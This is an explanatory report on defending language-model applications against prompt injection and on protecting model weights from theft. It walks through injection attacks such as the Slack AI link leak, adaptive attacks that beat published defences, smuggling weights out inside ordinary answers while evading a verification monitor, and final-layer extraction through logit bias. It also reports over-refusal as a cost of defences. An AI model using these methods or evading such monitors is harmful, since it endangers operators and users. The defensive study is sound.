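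The ticket is an indirect injection if the assistant reads it while working for someone other than the person who wrote it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) calls an injection direct when the end user types it, for example to make a translation service do some other job.

Training can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but only someone who can change the weights can train it. Every developer can design their application to limit the damage when the model follows such instructions anyway.

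### Instructions and data in one stream

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses early payphones to show what goes wrong when commands and data share a channel. When a caller hung up, the phone signalled the exchange with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the voices. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone, so a caller could blow it into the handset and phone for free. The phone companies eventually separated the signals from the voices. Databases solved SQL injection in a similar way, by accepting the command and the user's text as separate arguments.

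Language models do not separate instructions from data. Chat software marks where each message starts and who sent it, but those marks are more tokens in the same sequence, and the model learns from examples how much attention to pay to them. Ordinary fine-tuning makes this worse by rewarding the model for following instructions wherever they appear. A database never runs text it receives as an argument as a command, but training can only make a model less likely to follow instructions contained in data.

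### Ranking the sources

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking the sources of text, with the system message first, then the user, then tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranking ones. For instance, a shop's chatbot should agree to answer in Spanish, but not to sell an oven for $1.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" was split into pieces placed at different priority levels, and the target was the answer to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, the target was the answer the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-priority text, or a refusal if no sensible answer was possible. Every instruction in a web page or tool result counted as conflicting.

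The training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It improved resistance in all the main tests, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% against kinds of attack left out of the training. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks. Describing the ranking in the system prompt was far less effective than training. This matters to developers using hosted models, who can change only the prompt.

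Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's later version of the rule, which adds a rank for the developer between system and user. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and Cᵢ the answers that satisfy the source at rank i. Going down the ranks:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Each source can narrow the choice but cannot reopen what a higher one has ruled out.

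They trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule by reinforcement learning. A short Python program checked the answer to each task, for example by looking for a secret number that the model had to withhold. A second model wrote the hostile messages and revised them against the current version of GPT-5-Mini. Some tasks only looked forbidden, so a model that refused everything would fail them.

Average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Resistance rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, an outside test. The graders liked the model's answers to ordinary questions slightly less than before.

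The most informative part of the study used 127 paid testers, who could revise their attacks and shared a bounty for each kind of task they broke. They broke 36.2% of tasks before the model was trained and 11.7% afterwards, although only 0.4% of their individual attempts on the trained model worked. Adding a second model to check each answer reduced the share of tasks broken to 7.1%. These tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, so unfamiliar ones might be easier to break.

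*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and uses a loss that penalises violations of higher-ranked instructions more heavily.

A developer using a hosted model benefits from the provider's ranking of messages only if each piece of text goes in the right message. Wallace and colleagues advise keeping the task in the system message and sending third-party text separately. Pasting a retrieved web page into the system message gives that page the highest rank available.

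### Separators that data cannot imitate

The *StruQ* system has only two ranks, instruction and data, but it protects the boundary between them in ordinary code as well as in the weights:

1. A front end puts the instruction and the data in separate sections, marked by tokens reserved for this purpose.
2. It deletes from the data any string that would turn into a reserved token. It repeats this until none is left, since deleting one string can join up the halves of another.
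3. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples in this format. Half are ordinary. In the other half, the developer adds an extra instruction to the data wherever an example has any, and the target answer ignores it.

Some of the training attacks include a fake reply before the extra instruction, to suggest that the model has finished its first task. The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning:

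L = −log p(y⁺ | x)

Here x is the input with the extra instruction in it, and y⁺ is the answer to the real one.

On Llama-7B, this defence cut the success rate of fake replies that copied the real separators from 96% to 0%, without noticeably changing the quality of ordinary answers. Attacks that used the model's gradients to search for an effective string still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

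### Teaching the model which answer to avoid

One weakness of the *StruQ* loss is that it only raises the probability of the right answer. A model can produce so many different texts that this barely lowers the probability of the one the attacker wants. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore show the model both answers. They build each training example from two ordinary exercises:

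1. Take an exercise with an instruction and some data, such as a request for a Python function that tests whether a number is prime.
2. Add the instruction from another exercise to the data, such as a question about whether dinosaurs exist.
3. Label the Python function as the preferred answer, y⁺.
4. Label the reply about dinosaurs as the rejected answer, y⁻.

Nobody has to write attacks or rate answers by hand. The loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for training on pairs of answers:

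L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the differences count. The loss falls as the model moves probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and the comparison with π₀ discourages the model from drifting too far in other ways.

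*SecAlign* worked well on small models that answered single questions, but it failed on a larger model that used tools. When *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, the share of agent tasks that the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training examples had always put the planted instruction at the end, so the model had learned to ignore whatever came last, including the user's request. The researchers moved about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data and had the model write its own preferred and rejected answers, replacing those from an outdated model. Task completion then rose to 84.5%, higher than before any defence. The new training had stopped the model from repeating tool calls in loops, though the researchers could not say why.

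The table gives attack success rates before and after each kind of training. The tests differ, so the rows do not rank the methods.

| Method and model | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StruQ*, Llama-7B | Fake reply with the real separators | 96% | 0% |
| *StruQ*, Llama-7B | Gradient search | 97% | 58% |
| *SecAlign*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Strongest of three optimised attacks | 97% | 8% |
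| *Meta-SecAlign*, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Fixed attacks on agent tasks | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| *Meta-SecAlign*, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Fixed attacks on single requests | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| *Meta-SecAlign*, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Gradient search | 98.1% | 47.1% |

The 8% for *SecAlign* looks optimistic. In a later test by largely the same researchers, gradient search succeeded 28.8% of the time against a similar model with the same defence.

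*Meta-SecAlign* also tested commercial models, placing the attacks in a tool result, where the models' own defences should apply. Fixed attacks on agent tasks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On single requests, such as questions about a supplied text, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%. A developer should therefore test the kind of task the product performs, since a good result on agent tasks is little evidence that a summariser is secure.

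### A low success rate over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, the probability that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who can send the shop a hundred tickets is therefore more likely than not to succeed, even against a model that resists 99% of attacks.

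Real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38% after ten and over 99% after 100. The most likely explanation is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. For example, an attack that always works on 1% of tasks and never on the rest has a 1% success rate however many times the attacker repeats it. Attackers who learn from each failure have the opposite effect, raising the success rate over repeated attempts. The formula shows that a low single-attempt rate can understate the risk, but only a test with many attempts can measure the actual rate.

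Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. It describes the successor, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect injection, and it also reports an improvement for the smaller Sonnet 5. Such rankings help a developer choose between models, but to decide how much authority to give an agent, the developer needs the attack success rate after as many attempts as an attacker could plausibly make.

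### Adaptive attacks and the main reply to them

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including warnings in the prompt, special training and separate detectors (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). They tailored each attack to the defence and gave it plenty of computing power. The attacks got past all 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers also succeeded in every scenario.

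*Meta-SecAlign* was one of the 12 defences. Fixed attacks on agent tasks had succeeded against it about 2% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The study shows that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is almost worthless as evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. It doesn't prove that every defence will fail, and its attackers had more time and feedback than many real ones.

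The most substantial reply came a year later, from a team that included one of the study's researchers. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) identifies two faults in *Meta-SecAlign*. The first is in the loss, where the comparison with π₀ keeps the new model close to the original even on inputs that contain an attack, which the original handles badly. *SecPO* computes π₀ on the clean version of the input, so the comparison keeps the new model close to how the original answers without the attack.

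The second fault is that the training attacks were too easy. In the new method, another model rewrites each planted instruction, tests it against the current weights and keeps the most effective version after 240 tries. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers then reused the finished examples to train Qwen3.6-27B in seven hours on eight processors. These are the results for that model:

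| Test | No defence | *Meta-SecAlign* | *SecPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks on agent tasks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Up to 800 adaptive attempts per agent task | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Strong fixed attacks on realistic tasks in 12 fields | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Agent tasks completed with no attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

In a separate adaptive test on single requests, training on stronger attacks alone lowered the attack success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new loss lowered it further to 13.3%.

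This is real progress against the kind of attack that had beaten earlier defences. But the 8.8% figure comes from only seven successful attacks in 80 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. The researchers ran the attacks themselves, and they switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which many products use. They also assume that the application correctly labels all text as trusted or untrusted.

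Chen and colleagues don't consider the problem solved. They examined 140 attacks that still worked on the realistic tasks and found that the planted text often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of these attacks, the agent also finished what the user had asked for, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

Defences can also make a model less useful. In one test with 60 harmless tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, a difference of eight tasks. Excessive refusals accounted for much of Claude's shortfall.

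Developers who run their own models can use this work directly. The team published the training examples and the defended weights, including a compressed version that fits on one graphics card with 32 GB of memory. A company that fine-tunes the defended model on its own data should repeat the injection tests afterward, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

### Preparing an attack on a copy of the weights

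Publishing a defended model also lets attackers practise on it. Suppose the appliance shop runs *SecPO*'s Qwen model. An attacker can download the same files, build an imitation of the shop's assistant and test hundreds of tickets on it. They then send the shop only the one that worked, which doesn't trigger rate limits, bans or alerts for repeated failures. The relevant figure for the shop is therefore the attack success rate after hundreds of attempts.

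Practising an attack costs little. Chen and colleagues estimate that 800 attempts on each of 80 tasks cost less than $200 with inexpensive models, or about $2.50 per task. With a more expensive attacking model, the defence raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. This sixfold increase would deter attackers seeking small gains more than those seeking a company's customer records.

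An attacker who has the weights can also use gradients. The main *SecPO* tests exclude these attacks on the grounds that real attackers lack the weights and that the resulting strings are gibberish, which a simple filter can catch. The first reason doesn't hold for a developer who runs the published version, because attackers can download the same weights. The second reason is better, and the developer should add the filter, but it won't stop attacks that another model has written in ordinary sentences and tested on the downloaded copy.

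The provider of a hosted model can count an attacker's attempts, though the attacker can spread them over many accounts or practise on a similar open model first. A company that hosts its own model can make its system harder to imitate exactly by fine-tuning the model privately and keeping its prompt and tool list secret. But it shouldn't rely on these steps, because an assistant can reveal a good deal about its own setup.

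### Fewer permissions and approval for risky actions

Some attacks will get through, so the application has to limit what they can achieve. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving the model only the tools and permissions its task requires.

A fixed list of permissions still allows more than most tasks need. An assistant that can issue refunds can also do so while answering a question about descaling a kettle. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue that permissions should depend on the current request, and that each source of text should be limited in what it may decide. For example, a user can choose who receives a file. A retrieved document can supply facts for the file, but it shouldn't be able to choose the recipient or expand the agent's access. Their checker blocked the violations they tested without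 rejecting harmless actions.

The application can ask a person to approve actions that are expensive or hard to undo before it runs them. But if the user approves "send the refund" and the model fills in the amount and account afterwards, an attacker can still change both. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) ties each approval to the exact bytes that will run and lets it work only once. The model proposes an action in a structured form, a separate policy check decides whether to allow it, another component carries it out, and a fourth keeps the record.

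In tests on 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent's commands ran directly and 7.7% with this design. The design also blocked 11.1% of legitimate actions. When Jing reran some of the attacks on the real software, the overall rate was similar but individual results often differed, so the overall rate is more trustworthy than any single result.

An approval step also depends on the approver reading each request, and an employee who has to confirm a hundred routine refunds a day will probably stop reading them. The shop could let the code approve small refunds to the original payment card and ask a person only about large sums or new accounts.

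### Planning before reading untrusted text

A stricter design keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes the best-known example, CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any outside text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the documents and extracts values from them. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies security rules before each tool call.

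This gives a kind of protection that training can't. If a customer asks the shop's assistant to summarise a letter, the program has steps to read the letter and summarise it, and nothing in the letter can add a step that sends a refund. The protection holds even if the attacker completely fools the second model, as long as the code and its rules are correct. But the attacker can still corrupt the values. The summary may be false, and if the task is to pay an invoice, a planted account number can end up in the payment unless a rule checks it.

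The difficulty is that many tasks can't be planned in advance. Someone might ask an agent to do whatever the landlord's letter requires, and the necessary steps are in the letter. *Trident* (2026) tries to handle such tasks with three models:

- The planner chooses actions but never reads untrusted text.
- The data model reads untrusted text but has no permissions. It can only fill in fixed forms, so the planner receives a date or an amount, for example, and not a paragraph.
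- The policy model sets an upper limit on permissions before anyone reads untrusted data, and writes rules with blanks for details that will arrive later.

*ATrust* (2026) also objects that a rigid boundary discards information the task needs. Its method initially trusts only the user's request, then admits outside information that the task proves to require. With GPT-4o, on a test of tasks that need such information, this lowered the success rate of attacks from 37.8% to 4.37% while the agent completed more of its work. This flexibility also lets an attacker try to make planted text look essential, and the attacks that still succeed against *SecPO* show that this strategy already works.

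Even a developer who only calls a hosted model can build this separation, because it depends on how the application arranges its calls. It works best for products with a few well-defined tasks. For example, the shop could write the plan for a refund by hand and use a model only to read the customer's message.

### Planted documents and leaking links

Document search gives an attacker a convenient way in, because the application itself delivers the planted text to the victim. Chen and colleagues describe a case in their *SecAlign* paper that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Slack AI, an assistant that searches a company's messages:

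1. The attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there.
2. Another employee discusses something confidential in a private channel and later asks the assistant to find it.
3. The search returns both the confidential message and the attacker's instruction.
4. The model follows the instruction and writes a link whose address contains the secret.
5. The employee clicks the link, which sends the secret to the attacker.

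The permission check worked, since the employee was allowed to read both messages. The leak happened because the model combined private and public text in one answer, and the application then displayed a link to an arbitrary address.

An output check could have stopped this attack at the fourth step by using ordinary code to remove links and images that point outside an approved list. Detectors that try to recognise hostile text are less dependable. Nasr and colleagues bypassed each of the four detectors they tested at least 71% of the time, though they still consider detectors useful against careless attackers. Developers who have the model's weights can also use classifiers that read its internal activations.

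Some planted documents contain no instructions. A false bug report might lead a coding agent to install an attacker's package, and a forged returns policy might lead the shop's assistant to promise refunds that the shop doesn't owe. Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't prevent this, because the model is supposed to use the data. The shop has to control who can write to each part of the index. It can keep its returns policy in a collection that only staff can edit, and have the refund code check the purchase date itself. Customers can then use a ticket to make claims about an order, but not to set the refund rules.

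## Theft of the model and attacks on the servers that run it

Some attackers want to steal the model or take control of the machines it runs on. How much a developer could lose from theft depends on what the model's weights contain that the public can't already download.

A company that runs an unchanged public model loses almost nothing if the model is stolen. A laboratory that trained its own could lose most of what it spent, and RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A company that fine-tunes open weights privately falls between the two. A thief would get the results of the fine-tuning, any customer data the model memorised, and an exact copy on which to practise attacks. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider protects the model files, while the customer is responsible for the account and keys that give access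 to the model.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed more than 30 specialists from AI companies, security firms and government for *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study lists 38 ways to steal the weights, in nine groups. Any security team would recognise most of them, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, a forgotten copy on a less secure server and a compromised supplier. Others include bribery, extortion, hidden listening devices and armed break-ins. Only five are specific to AI, including copying a model through its answers. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 against real organisations.

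Protection against one group does little against the rest, since a perfectly patched server won't stop an employee who has permission to copy the files and a reason to sell them. RAND therefore defines five security levels by the attackers a whole system should withstand:

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Encryption, access logs, a second login factor |
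| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network except for production use, eight layers |

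These levels rest on expert judgement rather than measured break-in rates. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state attackers. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024.

The levels have nevertheless become common vocabulary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including laboratories and chip providers, to write a standard for SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort towards the same goal. Laboratories' progress is harder to establish. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, guesses that most leading laboratories have finished SL2 and are working towards SL3, but notes that none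 says so publicly.

RAND has since extended the scheme to the techniques behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can gather its weights onto a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. A thief might learn how to train a better model from one conversation, while copying the existing model might take days.

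SL2 is a reasonable target for a company with a privately tuned support model, since it consists mostly of ordinary good practice. But it does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

### Few copies and few ways in

Central storage comes before most other measures because nobody can monitor copies they don't know about. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a small number of managed locations, and copying the full model requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

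RAND also wants authorised users to work through an interface that never hands over the files, such as one that accepts text and returns text. The interface needs careful design, because even a function that returns one weight at a time will return all of them to someone who calls it often enough. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code against the weights with limited output, 50 access the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts wanted far fewer, and others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

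This conflicts with some of the benefits of holding the weights. Popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's internal activity read all the weights, so they don't meet RAND's SL3 rules unless the team runs them on an isolated network. A developer that scans its model for backdoors has to avoid creating another way to steal it.

Encryption protects stored weights, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to compute an answer, and an attacker who controls the machine can read them at that moment. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND's version works like this:

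1. The protected hardware generates an encryption key and never releases it.
2. The operator stores the weights in a form that only this key can decrypt.
3. The hardware runs only code that the security team has audited and signed.
4. That code decrypts the weights inside the protected area, computes the answer and outputs nothing else.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this approach. In mid-2024, though, RAND described it as not ready for production on graphics processors, and the available versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip. It also relies heavily on the third step, because if the audited code has a flaw that lets an attacker run commands inside the protected area, the hardware will protect the attacker's program too.

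### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

An attack on Anthropic shows how separating systems can help. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that AI agents got into the company's business software through third-party products. The security startup Cathedral ran the agents and disclosed the intrusion on 26 October. Cathedral says the agents reached salaries and job offers, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about the company's advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

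Anthropic confirmed that the agents accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said they never reached model weights, source code or customer conversations. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all its testing.

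A flaw in a supplier's product could have exposed the model if sales software and weight storage had shared administrators, passwords or a network, but it evidently did not. This outcome is weaker evidence about the defences around the weights themselves, because neither company's account describes a determined attempt to get through them. The Slack messages also illustrate the point Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make about methods, which leak from the kind of system the agents entered.

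A small company can apply the same separation cheaply by keeping its model servers in a separate cloud account, with their own administrators and no passwords shared with office software. It can let the support application send prompts to those servers but not read files.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Model weights are large, and answers are small. A limit on outgoing data can therefore slow a thief without troubling customers. The time needed to copy a model is:

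time = number of parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ permitted data rate

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 GB. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection and under a cap of 10 GB a day. The last row assumes a company that tuned a public model with a 10-million-parameter adapter.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | With a 10 GB daily cap |
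|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, two bytes each | 140 GB | About 19 minutes | 14 days |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 35 GB | Under 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| The adapter alone | 20 MB | Under a second | Under a second |

With the cap, a theft that could have taken minutes takes two weeks, which gives the security team time to notice it. The cap still allows about 2.5 billion tokens of answers a day, at roughly four bytes per token.

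The second row matters because compressed models often work nearly as well. RAND advises defenders to plan for 4-bit copies, and then to assume that the useful part of the model is smaller still, at most a tenth of the model's size in memory. That assumption cuts the 14 days to less than a day and a half. The cap doesn't protect adapters, because a thief can legally download the public base model and needs to steal only the 20 MB that the company added. A company in this position has to rely on access controls and encryption.

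Stricter limits soon interfere with normal service. At SL4, RAND suggests keeping all outgoing data below about 5% of the model's size per year. For the 140 GB model, that is 19 MB a day, or about 5 million tokens, which a popular product could use up in a few hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are valuable or impractical, and the answer probably depends on the ratio between the model's size and its daily output. A tight limit is more practical for a research server than for a public chatbot.

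In May 2025, Anthropic introduced preliminary controls on outbound bandwidth, which can block traffic when unusual use suggests theft. They were among more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights. The company says it also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why as part of the bandwidth work.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

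An attacker who controls the server can smuggle data out inside the permitted traffic. At many points in an answer, several next tokens are plausible, and a tampered server can choose among them to encode the data. The answer reads normally, and an accomplice with an ordinary customer account decodes it.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking a model's answers on a second, trusted server. Models choose tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so the trusted server should choose the same tokens when given the same prompt, weights and seed. Small rounding differences between machines sometimes change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied, and a thief can hide stolen data among these mismatches. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers estimated that the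 method would limit hidden leakage to less than 0.5% of the traffic, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the 2025 detector with a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first token the detector classes as dangerous. The detector missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed and raised a false alarm on every honest stream in the same tests. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the 2025 paper did not specify how to combine results over time, but an operator would have had to choose some rule for doing so.

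Their own monitor gathers evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by:

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch where the trusted server's decision wasn't close, and otherwise 0. The value q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers do this, and λ is a stake set from earlier answers only. On an honest server, the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. (The full version averages seven such scores with different definitions of "close", and the possibility of a bad estimate of q brings the total false-alarm limit to 1%.)

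This monitor caught every simulated theft in which the thief didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knew the seed could restrict the hidden data to close decisions. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the monitor then detected none of the attacks within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, 0.03 bits per token.

At that rate, 2.5 billion tokens a day could leak about 9.5 MB, so stealing a 35 GB model would take ten years. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, perhaps a dozen long answers. Operators should therefore keep keys and passwords off the model server and, where the design allows, keep the seed secret from that server. All of this requires the weights and a second trusted machine, so only the party that runs the model can do it.

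### Recovering a layer from detailed outputs

Someone with only an API account can also recover information about the weights if the interface returns enough detail. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

The last step of a language model multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a matrix W to give one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

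z = W · h

A vocabulary might have 100,000 tokens, while d is only a few thousand. However varied the prompts, every list of scores is a mixture of the same d columns of W. An attacker can exploit this in three steps:

1. Collect the full list of scores for more than d prompts.
2. Count how many independent directions the lists contain. The answer is d, the model's internal width, which companies often keep secret.
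3. Use a standard matrix decomposition to calculate W · G, where G is an unknown square matrix. This is the final layer, expressed in different coordinates.

No commercial service known to the researchers returned the full list. Some did return the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. OpenAI's interface accepted biases from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens. An attacker could give a large equal bias to a handful of tokens, which pushed them to the top of the list. Subtracting one log probability from another cancels both the bias and the normalising term, leaving the true difference between the two scores:

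log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

If the service shows scores for five tokens per request and the attacker always includes the same reference token, each request yields four new scores. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 25,000 requests per prompt, which are easy to automate.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The more efficient attack needs both logit bias and log probabilities, so a service can stop it by rejecting requests that combine them or by reporting log probabilities from before the bias is applied. An attacker with only logit bias can still extract some information by searching for the bias at which one token overtakes another, but this takes many more requests.

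The attack recovers only the final layer, which is a small part of a model. In a 70-billion-parameter model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that layer has about 819 million parameters, or 1.2% of the total. Companies that train from scratch have the most reason to care, because anyone can already download a close approximation of the final layer of a tuned public model. Open-source servers often offer both features, and an operator who doesn't need them should turn them off.

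### Copying behaviour on a large scale

Most people who copy a model don't need its weights, because they can use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most providers forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese laboratories of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

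| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, coordination of tools |

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request data and reports from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to the new one within 24 hours.

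More accusations followed. In June, Anthropic attributed its largest known distillation case to operators linked to Alibaba, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026) puts that operation at 151 million exchanges. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation.

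OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September, describes a more specific target, the model's protected reasoning, which OpenAI leaves out of the final answer. The operators manipulated conversations so that the model reproduced this reasoning. They did not break encryption or enter a database. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that the accused lab was Moonshot.

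These accounts come from competitors and from a government with an interest in the outcome. Chen and Zhang quote an expert who used to head the industry research institute of the Chinese company SenseTime. He or she calls distillation a common technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back. Large numbers of exchanges show that somebody collected many answers, but not how much those answers improved the resulting models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's overall role in China's AI sector.

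Rate limits work poorly here because the requests are spread across so many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 700 per account, which many honest businesses would exceed. Banning accounts also achieves little when a reseller has replacements ready. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. According to the US advisory, some operators switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them.

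Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, or thousands of variations on one prompt. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for the education, research and startup programmes that copiers abused most, shares technical clues with other companies, and is working on ways to make answers less useful for training. It gives no figures for how well these measures work. Account checks can't stop a copier who never opens an account, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, identifies conversations bought from third parties as the harder problem.

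A small developer can't run this kind of investigation and seldom needs to. A competitor that copies the appliance shop's assistant by asking it a few thousand questions gets a good imitation of the shop's tone and product advice, but not the order records, which the application fetches only for a logged-in customer. Limiting how many questions each customer can ask still makes sense, as long as the shop expects this only to make copying more expensive.

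### Flaws in inference servers

The software that serves a model is large, new and fast-changing, and it often has access to the weights and every user's prompts. Security researchers found serious flaws in several widely used model servers in 2025 and 2026.

In November 2025, the security company Oligo described a group of flaws it called ShadowMQ. Components of an inference server often run on several machines and exchange messages. In software from Meta, NVIDIA, the vLLM and SGLang projects and others, some components decoded these messages with Python's pickle format, so anyone able to send a message to an exposed component could run code there. The flaw spread because projects copied one another's code. SGLang's developers noted in a comment that their file came from vLLM.

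Three other cases started with requests that looked more ordinary:

- NVIDIA's Triton server returned an error message that revealed the name of a private area of memory. The security company Wiz showed in August 2025 that an attacker could pass this name to a public feature, read and write the memory, and take over the server.
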